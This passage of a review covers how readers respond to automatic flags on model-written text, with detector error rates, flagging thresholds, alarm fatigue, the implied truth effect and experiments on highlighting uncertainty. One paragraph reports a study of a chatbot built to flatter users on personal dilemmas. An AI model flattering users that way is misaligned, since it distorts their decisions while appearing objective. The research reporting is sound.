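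Detectors that have been tested show the same dependence. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector's results with human labels on a small sample of financial text written by language models. For one type of error, sensitivity was 54.3%, the false-alarm rate 12.0% and precision 67.9%. Precision was that high only because errors of this type were common. The three rates imply that about a third of the labelled items contained such an error. In the 200-claim report, the same detector would raise about 28 flags, only 5 of them correct, and would miss 4 or 5 errors.

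In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested software that looks for invented or garbled references in scientific papers. They calculated precision, the share of flagged references that are actually bad, assuming that 2% of all references are bad, which they consider realistic for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independent checkers, at about 16%, but it caught only 48% of the bad references. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each caught about 91%, but in a list of 200 references with 4 bad ones, Opus would raise about 30 false alarms and DeepSeek about 138.

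The false-alarm rate can also change after someone has set the threshold. In Kim and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main test set, which were mostly to papers from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 76% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, which were newer than its training data. This is a concern for analytic reports because they are mostly about recent events.

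### When a flag is worth a check

Let p now be the probability that one particular claim is wrong. Checking the claim costs c. If the claim is wrong, the check finds the error with probability q and so avoids a loss L. The expected saving is pqL, and the check is worthwhile if pqL > c. The software should therefore flag the claim when

p > c/(qL)

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, a missed error leads to 4 hours of later corrections, and a check of a wrong claim finds the error half the time. The threshold for flagging a claim is then a 5/(0.5 × 240) chance of being wrong, or about 0.04. A claim with a 5% chance of being wrong should be flagged, even though 19 of every 20 such flags would be false alarms. In the 200-claim report, where 5% of claims are wrong, an analyst without a detector should check every claim. The detector is useful because it identifies 173 claims whose average chance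 of being wrong, 1.2%, is too low to justify a check.

The rule applies to the least suspicious claim that the software flags, not to the average flagged claim. In the example, 30% of the flagged claims are wrong, but that average does not show whether the threshold is in the right place. If a slightly lower threshold flagged 20 more claims, one of them wrong, the extra flags would still be worth having even though only 5% of them were correct.

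The loss from an error varies between claims in the same report. If a wrong date for a press conference would take ten minutes to correct, the threshold for that claim is 5/(0.5 × 10) = 1, and no score could justify a flag. For the claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, L was so large that the threshold was close to zero, so someone should check such a claim whatever its score.

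The threshold also depends on q, the chance that a check finds the error. A reader who opens the source may still overlook a dropped caveat, so q is low for this kind of error and the threshold is higher. A link that opens the document at the right passage reduces c, the effort of checking, and may raise q, so it justifies more flags.

The rule assumes that the detector's score is a calibrated probability, but Bouchard and colleagues found only moderate calibration at best. It also assumes that the reader does not damage the report by "correcting" claims that were right. The reader can skip some flagged claims and check some unflagged ones without invalidating the rule. If the reader checks a flagged claim with probability v<sub>f</sub> and an unflagged one with probability v<sub>u</sub>, adding a flag changes the expected benefit by (v<sub>f</sub> − v<sub>u</sub>)(pqL − c), which is positive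 under the same condition as long as v<sub>f</sub> is larger. The rule also assumes that adding a flag does not change how the reader responds to other claims, which experiments with alarms give reason to doubt.

Often nobody can estimate L. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes another approach for experts reviewing AI-generated solutions to scientific problems. The approach caps the share of valid solutions that the software may reject, then filters out as many invalid ones as possible to save the experts' time. For a report, the equivalent would be to cap the share of errors that the detector may miss, for example at one in ten, and choose the threshold that meets the cap with the fewest flags. Someone still has to decide how many missed errors are tolerable.

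### How flags change what readers check

Suppose an analyst without flags checks a share v<sub>0</sub> of the claims in a report. With flags, the analyst checks a share v<sub>f</sub> of the flagged claims and v<sub>u</sub> of the unflagged ones. If every check of a wrong claim succeeds, the analyst finds a share v<sub>0</sub> of the errors without flags. With flags the share is

s·v<sub>f</sub> + (1 − s)·v<sub>u</sub>

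The first term covers the errors that the detector flags and the second those that it misses. Flags increase the number of errors found only if this sum is greater than v<sub>0</sub>, which means

s > (v<sub>0</sub> − v<sub>u</sub>) / (v<sub>f</sub> − v<sub>u</sub>)

Suppose the analyst checks 30% of claims when a report has no flags, and 90% of flagged claims and 5% of unflagged claims when it does. The analyst then finds more errors with flags than without if the detector's sensitivity is above 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. The detector in the example has a sensitivity of 0.8, well above that. With its flags, the analyst would find 7.3 of the 10 errors on average instead of 3, using 33 checks instead of 60.

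Some checkers fall below this level. The simplest one that Kim and colleagues tested only looks up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. It raised false alarms on 4% of good references but caught only 22% of bad ones. The analyst in the example would find about 24% of the bad references with its flags and 30% without them.

The result is sensitive to the reader's behaviour. The table uses the 200-claim report and the same detector throughout.

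| Reader's behaviour | Flagged claims checked | Unflagged claims checked | Number of checks | Errors found (of 10) | Break-even sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no flags, checks 30% of all claims | – | – | 60 | 3.0 | – |
| Checks most flags, little else | 90% | 5% | 33 | 7.3 | 0.29 |
| Checks most flags, and the rest as before | 90% | 30% | 76 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Ignores most flags after many false alarms | 40% | 5% | 19 | 3.3 | 0.71 |
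| Checks only 30% of flags, to match their precision | 30% | 5% | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |

In the last case, even a perfect detector would do only as well as reading without flags. False alarms can also affect the result by reducing the share of flags that readers check, although the false-alarm rate is not in the break-even formula.

The break-even formula counts errors but does not include the work of checking. The reader in the last row finds 0.5 fewer errors than a reader without flags, but makes 43 fewer checks. This trade-off is worthwhile if missing an error is less than about 86 times as bad as making one more check. It would not be worthwhile in a report that might send a boarding party to a ship, because a missed error there would be much more serious.

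The assumption that every check succeeds matters only if flags change the success rate. If checks find half the errors with or without flags, the break-even stays at 0.29 because both sides of the comparison halve. But suppose unaided checks find 80% of errors, while an analyst hurrying through a queue of flags finds 40%. The break-even then rises to (0.24 − 0.02)/(0.36 − 0.02), or about 0.65.

The model also assumes that an analyst without flags is no more likely to check a wrong claim than a correct one. An experienced analyst may do better by picking out claims that look odd. If that analyst would have checked half of the wrong claims unaided, the break-even is 0.53. The model also treats all errors as equally harmful, so it would not show the problem with a detector that caught eight wrong dates but missed two wrong conclusions.

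### Compliance and reliance

The two checking rates correspond to a distinction psychologists draw between compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. Reliance in this sense is narrower than overreliance. A reader with high compliance checks most flagged claims, and one with high reliance checks few unflagged ones.

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested the distinction after an experiment in which students used a warning indicator to help them find faults in a simulated production process. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students had to judge. An underline beneath a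 doubtful sentence is similarly close to what the reader must judge, so a false alarm there may also be hard to ignore.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) analysed how people should respond to warnings. Compliance should depend on precision, the chance that an alarm is genuine. Reliance should depend on the chance that all is well when there is no alarm. In the 200-claim report these figures are 30% and 98.8%, so a reader could reasonably be sceptical of each flag and still trust the unflagged text.

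### False-alarm fatigue

People who experience many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this effect in four experiments with 256 participants. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of each container of product. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised alarms on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty to produce precision levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They told participants the system's hit and error rates before the main task.

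In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check the alarms. Those working with 10% precision acted on about 16% of alarms in the second half of the session, while those with 70% or 90% precision acted on nearly all. Of the 35 participants at 50% precision or below, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and another 16 acted on some and ignored others.

Acting on only some alarms is a poor strategy when there is no way to tell true ones from false. If 30% of alarms are genuine, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while someone who acts on a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The second strategy is called probability matching, and Manzey and colleagues note that most participants in a 1995 study by Bliss and colleagues chose something close to it. The last row of the table above shows a reader who treats flags this way.

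The second experiment let 80 new participants check each alarm against data that were always correct. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not earn points on the arithmetic task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. At 10% and 30% precision, participants checked nearly every alarm, and only two of the 32 in those groups ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the session.

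Participants with the least precise alarms made the most accurate decisions about them. They were right in 98% of cases when 10% of alarms were genuine, compared with 87% when 90% were genuine, because people who mostly saw genuine alarms often acted without checking. A report's reader would make the equivalent mistake by deleting a flagged claim without opening its source. More precise flags save effort, but they may make readers less likely to check each flagged claim.

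In the third experiment a check took about 14 seconds, and participants checked slightly less often. In the fourth they also had to open and close valves in a set order. Fatigue then returned at 10% precision, where participants ignored most alarms and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

These results suggest that readers may still pay attention to flags that are right only 30% of the time if checking is easy. But the participants could settle each doubt within seconds, and they worked for less than an hour. An analyst may need ten minutes to check a flag against a long filing, may still be unsure afterwards, and may see such flags every day for months. Doctors, who work under similar pressure, override many of the alerts on their screens.

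Fatigue limits how far a designer should lower the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.4. The report then has about 86 flags, with a precision of 11%. If the analyst still checks 90% of flags and 5% of unflagged claims, the number of errors found rises from 7.3 to 8.6. If the analyst checks only 40% of flags, the number falls to 3.8. The lower threshold helps only if the analyst checks at least 77% of the flags, or about 66.

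If the software flags every claim, sensitivity is 1, but the flags don't show which claims to check, and a single warning at the top of the report would be just as useful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested permanent warnings of this kind on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. One banner above the chat disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, a second disclosed that it was sycophantic, and a third also described the possible effects of sycophancy. The two banners that mentioned sycophancy made people think the chatbot was less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The study did not measure source checking, and a personal dilemma has no source document to check.

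A better detector can avoid part of the trade-off. Kim and colleagues combined a rule-based reference checker with a language model that checked only the references the rules could not settle. The combination caught 99% of bad references with a false-alarm rate of 4%. They treat this as an upper limit because they developed the rule-based checker alongside the test. Giving a language model search tools without such rules made the results worse. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some genuine papers.

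### Relying on silence

Manzey and colleagues also recorded what participants did when the system showed a green light, which meant it had found no fault. In the second experiment, participants almost never checked green lights when 98% of them were correct, but checked about 40% when 93% were correct. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, the same drop in accuracy raised the share they checked to only about 9%. The unflagged claims in the 200-claim report are 98.8% correct, so the assumption that readers check 5% of them may be too high. But participants knew how often the green light was right, whereas an analyst usually doesn't know how often a detector's unflagged claims are correct.

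False alarms might also make people less likely to trust the absence of a warning. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, the students saw a red or green cue that was sometimes wrong. They relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, they gave no weight to green cues either, although 90% of the green cues were correct. Changing the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on how far the students followed red ones.

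If readers of reports reacted this way, false alarms would have a useful side effect. A reader who gave no weight to the absence of a flag would check unflagged claims as often as before, and the break-even sensitivity would fall to zero. But Manzey and colleagues found no such effect, although they had not designed their experiments to test for it. Their participants relied on green lights even when 90% of alarms were false.

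The effort of checking may explain the difference. The students saw every image anyway, so checking took no extra effort, whereas Manzey's participants had to leave other work to check a container. An analyst who has to open and read a source is more like Manzey's participants.

### The implied truth effect

Putting warnings on some items can make the unmarked ones more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed this with news headlines. They attribute the effect to readers not knowing whether fact-checkers approved an untagged headline or never looked at it.

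The inference follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false, and that there is a 40% chance that fact-checkers, who make no mistakes, have examined it. A true headline never gets a warning, and a false one has a 60% chance of not getting one. If the headline has no warning, the probability that it is true rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. If the fact-checkers also stamp the true headlines they have examined, true and false headlines are equally likely to have no mark, so the probability that an unmarked headline is true stays at 0.5.

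In the first study, 5,271 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half of them saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tagged headlines had an average rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group that saw no tags. Ratings of untagged headlines were higher in the group that saw tags, at 0.229 compared with 0.220 for false headlines and 0.542 compared with 0.530 for true ones. The effects were small, but the average rise for all untagged headlines was about a third as large as the fall for tagged ones.

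In the second study, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers used a more conspicuous mark, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, and put it on three quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones.

| False headlines | Share that people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No marks in use | 29.8% |
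| Marked "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unmarked, when others had "FALSE" | 36.2% |
| Unmarked, when others had "FALSE" or "TRUE" | 26.9% |

When only "FALSE" marks were in use, 38% of participants said they thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, compared with 16% when both marks were in use. Trusting unmarked headlines more was partly reasonable, because with only "FALSE" marks, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of the full set. But the same reasoning made the four false ones more persuasive.

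Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than about a third of false headlines carry warnings, the warnings increase the average belief in false headlines and their spread. The break-even formula gives a similar answer for the second study, with sharing in place of checking: (36.2 − 29.8)/(36.2 − 16.1) = 0.32. For the accuracy ratings in the first study, it gives 0.21. The closeness of these figures to the 0.29 in the invented example is a coincidence.

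Participants judged the headlines without a source to open, and the researchers measured belief and willingness to share, not checking. The effect could be weaker in reports, because an analyst has a duty to check and may know that the software is fallible. But it could also be stronger, because a detector scores every claim in the draft, which makes it easier to assume that an unflagged claim has passed a test.

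Other kinds of label have given mixed results. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to misinformation that used ordinary images. It suggests implied truth as one possible reason, and notes that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labelled headlines as AI-generated.

A designer could copy the "TRUE" stamp by marking claims that the software checked against a source and found supported differently from claims it could not check. Readers could then tell these apart, but the software would mark some errors as supported. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, the stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no mark.

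### Tests on model-written text

The alarm and headline experiments did not use text written by language models, so the checking rates in the model remain assumptions. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a probe for marking doubtful passages, warns that users may think the unmarked text in an answer has been checked. This risk is greatest for the consistent, confident errors that such detectors tend to miss. *SpanUQ* advises designers to avoid any display that implies that unmarked text has been verified, but does not test how readers respond.

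Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of highlighting on readers in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. They used GPT-5 to write documents about fictional companies and answers to questions about those companies, and planted up to two errors in each answer. Twelve participants answered three quiz questions about each of 80 answers, and could click a button to open the documents. They got 78.1% of the quiz questions right without highlights, and between 84.4% and 87.5% with three versions of highlighting.

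This supports the use of flags when the detector is very good. The detector highlighted all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, a precision of 85%. Because the detector missed no errors, the main experiment could not show whether readers neglect unmarked text. The task was also easier than most real ones because GPT-5 produced the text and then served as the detector.

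Afterwards, the researchers gave the same people 20 more answers and reversed the detector's labels in half of them. Participants scored 78.6% on the answers with reversed labels, about the same as without highlights in the main experiment, and 90.0% on the others. Difficulty or tiredness may explain some of the gap, since the two sets contained different questions and everyone did this part last. Kamei and colleagues found no clear difference in how often people opened the documents, so there is no sign that participants checked more to compensate for the misleading highlights.

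## Highlighting doubtful words, steps or whole answers

A designer has to decide how to show readers a detector's scores. The same doubt can appear as a red word, a shaded sentence, a diagram of the model's reasoning or one percentage under the whole answer. Experiments with these displays have given conflicting results. In one, colouring doubtful numbers doubled the share of people who chose correctly. In another, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning made people much less likely to open a source.

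### Design choices

The most basic choice is what to mark. In the sentence "The ship's forty crates hold pump housings bound for the Harrowport waterworks," the software could mark the word "Harrowport", the phrase "bound for the Harrowport waterworks" or the whole sentence. It could also mark a step in the reasoning, such as inferring the contents of all forty crates from the two that were opened, or give the whole report a single score.

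A smaller mark shows the reader more exactly what to check, but it has to be in the right place. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a detector made from a language model with written instructions. The detector marked at least part of 74.9% of the passages that people had labelled as wrong, but the edges of its marks were often far off. Marks that were too long included 23 extra words on average, and marks that were too short left out an average of 31. Either error is about as long as a sentence, so marking a single word with a detector like this one would suggest more precision than it has.

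Some doubts arise only when passages are compared. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people read model-written texts and highlight whatever seemed doubtful. One reader noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and, later in the text, as first detected in 1968. Either date could be right on its own, so a mark would have to connect the two sentences to show the problem.

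Designers also have to decide whether to colour text that scored well. Marking it green can limit the implied truth effect, as "TRUE" stamps on headlines can, but the software will also mark some errors green.

Flags can show uncertainty with two colours, continuous shading or exact figures. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used red for tokens with a probability below about 37% and pink for those between 37% and 61%. Exact figures give more information but mislead if the scores are poorly calibrated.

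Some tools let the reader set the threshold with a slider. A reader in a hurry can then look at only the most doubtful passages, but someone tired of false alarms can move the slider until the flags disappear.

### Early work on code

Programmers had tools for highlighting doubtful output before most analysts did. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model. They compared plain code with two highlighted versions, one marking the tokens with the lowest probability and the other marking the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

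Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over code without highlighting. Highlighting tokens that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes. In one example, the model had written "1" where the code needed "-1". The second method highlighted that error, while the first highlighted the function's name, which could have been any of many equally good names.

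The edit-based marks were unusually good because they came from nine other programmers who had already corrected the same code. A tool for new code would have to predict the edits. Programmers can also check code quickly by running it, while reports have no similarly quick check.

Participants preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted explanations of the marks and control over the threshold.

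### Coloured numbers in model-based search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first measured how often people accept a model's unmarked errors. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and had them choose delivery vehicles by picking, from each of five pairs of cars, the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links.

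On the first four pairs, the groups were about equally accurate, at 92% with the search engine and 95% with the model, but the model's users took about half as long. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this pair, 93% of the search engine's users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the model's users.

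The model's answer completely determined which car people chose. Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 received a wrong answer about the fifth pair, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them rephrased the question or looked up any of the measurements separately. The two groups rated the reliability of their results almost identically, so those who received wrong answers apparently did not notice.

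In a second experiment, 120 people compared three pairs of cars using GPT-3, an older model whose token probabilities were available. All participants had the same tool, and only the colouring of the measurements differed. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the last pair, which again included the 4Runner, the shares who chose correctly were:

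| Display | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red for doubtful numbers | 53% |
| Red for doubtful numbers, green for the rest | 58% |

With about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two colour schemes is too small to show whether green helped. Green may have slowed people down, since those who saw both colours took longer on the first two pairs, where the model's answers were mostly right. In pilot tests, schemes with more than two colours worked less well.

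The red numbers led more people to follow up when the answer was often wrong. Among participants with coloured text who began by requesting the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second pair, where the answer was usually right, compared with 15 of 31 on the third pair, where it was often wrong. About half of these people still did not follow up on the third pair.

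A participant who saw a red number and asked again would get the right figure, because the researchers had put the correct measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one on the third pair. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake, and asking it again does not verify the answer. The tool had no source links, so the experiment could not show whether red numbers lead people to open a source. Participants who saw colours were more likely to complain about the lack of sources, which suggests that some would have used them.

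The choice of what to colour probably helped too. Unlike a function name, a car's cargo space has only one correct value, so a low probability for that number is more likely to mean the model had little basis for it. Analytic reports contain many such figures, and colouring only numbers, dates and names might avoid many false alarms on ordinary words.

*Uncertainty highlighting*, an entry in Microsoft's design guidelines, presents this colouring as one way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with the system's actual users.

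### Preference, ease and trust

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of displays, but participants rated them instead of using them to make decisions. In the first experiment, 104 IBM employees saw a question about Beyoncé's films, a source text and an answer that the researchers had written to be about half wrong. The employees rated the plain answer and then six marked versions of it.

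Three of the versions marked single terms and three marked phrases. In each group, one version coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, one coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and one showed numerical scores with coloured underlines. A second experiment repeated the ratings with another 104 employees, using questions about medicine and human resources.

Participants liked full colouring of phrases best in both experiments. In the first, 53% preferred marks on phrases and 27% marks on terms. Average ratings of how easily people could judge the answer's accuracy, on a seven-point scale, were less consistent.

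| Display | Ease, first experiment | Ease, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Terms, all coloured | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Terms, with scores | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Full colouring of phrases was significantly better than plain text in the first experiment only. In the second, no display was significantly better, and the two term-level displays in the table were significantly worse. Do and colleagues suggest that too many marks may have overwhelmed people. The first answer had 10 marked terms, and the later ones had 17 and 39. A report of several pages would have many more.

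Trust rose more consistently. In the first experiment, participants' trust in the answering system averaged 2.63 out of 7 for the plain version and between 3.21 and 3.62 for the marked versions. In the second, five of the six displays raised trust significantly. Do and colleagues recommend such displays to increase trust and suggest they may also help people match their trust to the system's reliability.

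Participants came to trust the system more even though its answer was half wrong, with the same errors in every version, so their higher trust is not evidence of better checking. They may have trusted it more because it marked its errors, which would be reasonable, since the marks were accurate by design. The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment and calculated them from a known correct answer in the second. A real detector would sometimes colour an error green, and a reader who had learned to trust the colours would then be less likely to catch it.

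A trust rating also does not show what a reader will do. One analyst might give a tool six out of seven because its flags are useful starting points for checking, while another might give it the same rating because they trust it enough to skip the sources. Do and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted the source text, which was already on the screen, or test whether they could find the errors.

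The evidence that trust became better matched to reliability is weak too. In the first experiment, the 17 people who had thought the plain answer fairly accurate trusted the system less after seeing the marks, and the other 87 trusted it more. But people who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the next time, so some of this pattern would appear even if the marks had no effect. Every participant also saw the plain answer first, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the marks from that of rating the same answer again.

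### Words, steps and whole answers compared

Villavicencio and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinion. They recruited 275 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. They sought people who had a university degree and experience of language models, and who did not have a medical job.

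Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the sources listed under the answer or use a Google search box beside it. The software recorded both actions.

A group of 48 people saw the answers without any scores. Three more groups of 48 saw the same answers with uncertainty displayed at different levels.

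| Level | Where the score came from | What the reader saw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | The model's self-reported uncertainty | A red bar with a percentage |
| Steps | Self-reported uncertainty for each argument, adjusted afterwards | A diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a percentage |
| Words | Token probabilities | Darker red for less probable words, exact scores on hovering, and a slider to set the threshold |

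The main results were as follows, with an asterisk for a statistically significant difference from the group without scores.

| Measure | No scores | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Reported relying on the model's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
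| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Participants who saw step-level scores also checked less. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%. The other two displays did not significantly change either rate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

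Word-level marks raised agreement with the model without making people more accurate, and the figures for right and wrong answers show why. Without scores, people agreed with 82.7% of the model's right answers and 51.7% of its wrong ones. With word-level marks, they agreed with 88.6% of the right answers and 57.3% of the wrong ones. Since half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

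- without scores, (82.7 + 48.3) / 2 = 65.5%
- with word-level marks, (88.6 + 42.7) / 2 = 65.7%

The marks made people more willing to accept all answers, right or wrong, so they gained about as much accuracy on the right answers as they lost on the wrong ones. In a report with few errors, the same shift would make readers more accurate overall, but they would miss more of the errors. The evidence for the rise in agreement is fairly weak. The rise was significant at the 5% level, but the researchers compared the groups on about ten measures, and one or two such differences could arise by chance.

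With step-level scores, by contrast, people opened fewer sources and said they relied more on the model, but they agreed with it no more often and felt less sure of their own answers. A designer who looked only at agreement or confidence would miss the drop in checking, which appears only in the logs. The lower confidence might even suggest that the display had made people suitably cautious.

Some of the paper's figures for clicking are inconsistent. It reports that the step-level group opened a link on 11.8% of questions when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Half of the answers were right, so the overall rate should be about 16%, but the main estimate is 31.8%. A table of the same comparison gives 20.2% and 36.6%, which fit the main estimate better. The table's confidence interval for another click rate extends to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share. The direction of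 the main result is probably right, because web searches and participants' own reports agree with it, but its exact size is uncertain.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of granularity, because the three levels differ in where the scores came from and how the screen looked, as well as in the size of the unit. The diagram for step-level scores might have reduced clicking even if it had contained no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by arguing that real systems score words and arguments by different methods, and that a uniform display would be artificial. That makes the study useful for choosing among these three displays, but its results do not support a general rule about words, steps and whole answers.

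Mei and colleagues removed part of this problem by using the same scoring software for two displays. One labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, ranked smaller passages by how doubtful they were, explained each doubt and let the reader set the threshold. Eighteen people used both displays to review texts for a colleague. They had to make exactly five checks on each text, such as looking at a Wikipedia page or questioning a model.

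With sentence labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error. With U-Lens they used 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 72.5% of the passages they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with sentence labels, but this difference was not significant.

So smaller targets can help people decide where to check, though the ranking and explanations may have contributed as much as the targets' size. Because everyone had to make five checks, the experiment could not show whether U-Lens affects how often people check. Six participants worried that concentrating on the suggested passages fragmented their reading. One of them said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully".

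### Why the results conflict

Differences in the quality of the marks may explain these results. The programmers benefited from marks that pointed to likely errors but not from marks on improbable words. The car buyers' red numbers were reliable because the researchers had designed the task that way. Kamei and colleagues told participants that the marks were imperfect, but participants still did worse on answers with reversed labels.

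Better highlights do not always produce better results, however. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional editors correct machine translations with different kinds of highlighting. They found only modest differences between highlights made by people and those made by software. The subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed mattered more. Professional editors compare a translation with the original anyway, so highlights may add little.

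The medical study also suggests that people can fail to use good scores. In the whole-answer display, the four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. A reader who rejected every answer with a score above 50% would have been right on five of these seven questions, or 71%. The people who saw the scores were right 61.7% of the time across all eight questions. Villavicencio and colleagues instead propose that overconfident scores may explain why accuracy did not improve.

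The readers could not have known that the scores would be this informative. Some complained that they did not understand where the scores came from, and some noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. A detector that is accurate on average may be of little use to a reader who has not seen its accuracy record.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. The car buyers needed one measurement and could get it by asking again. The medical questions required people to find and interpret information about drugs and diseases, and some of the links did not work. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but answered only half the questions correctly.

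Some of the errors were easier to find than that suggests. The model wrongly answered that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved spironolactone for acne. The sources listed under the answer included one titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means the regulator has not approved that use. A reader who knew the term and read the list could have caught the error without opening any of the sources.

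When readers cannot check what they read, a mark can only make them more or less willing to accept it. Bo and colleagues tested this with 400 people, who answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers told them not to consult outside sources, and made good and bad advice equally common on the logic questions.

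On the logic questions, people resisted bad advice 44% of the time without highlights and 62% of the time with highlights on low-probability words, so overreliance fell. But the share who followed good advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, although that drop was not statistically significant by itself. If good and bad advice had been equally common, the share of right decisions would have risen only from 55% to 57%. People who saw the highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and on the logic questions their confidence rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

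Difficulty can help explain why accuracy improved for the car buyers but not in the medical study. All four groups in the medical study had the same questions and links, so difficulty cannot explain why step-level scores reduced clicking.

A more promising explanation for the drop in clicking is that readers treated the diagram as a substitute for a source. A car buyer who sees a number in red learns that it may be wrong but not what the correct number is, so the buyer has to look further. The step-level diagram set out and rated arguments for and against the model's answer, so a reader who wondered whether there was any reason to doubt the answer could find a response on the screen. Reading the diagram may have felt like checking, but it was not verification because the arguments and ratings all came from the model.

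Participants' comments fit this account. Twelve people in the step-level group said they had not verified the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group. One person in the step-level group saw no need to because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues also suggest that people used the diagram to verify answers instead of consulting outside sources.

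Highlights that show support can have a similar effect. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model tags the facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them, and software colours the tagged text. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. With the colours, they accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without them. But they identified only 55% of the wrong answers, a smaller share than without colours. An answer can visibly use the right facts and still contain bad reasoning. Colour that links a quotation to its place in a source carries the same risk, though it also shows the reader where to check.

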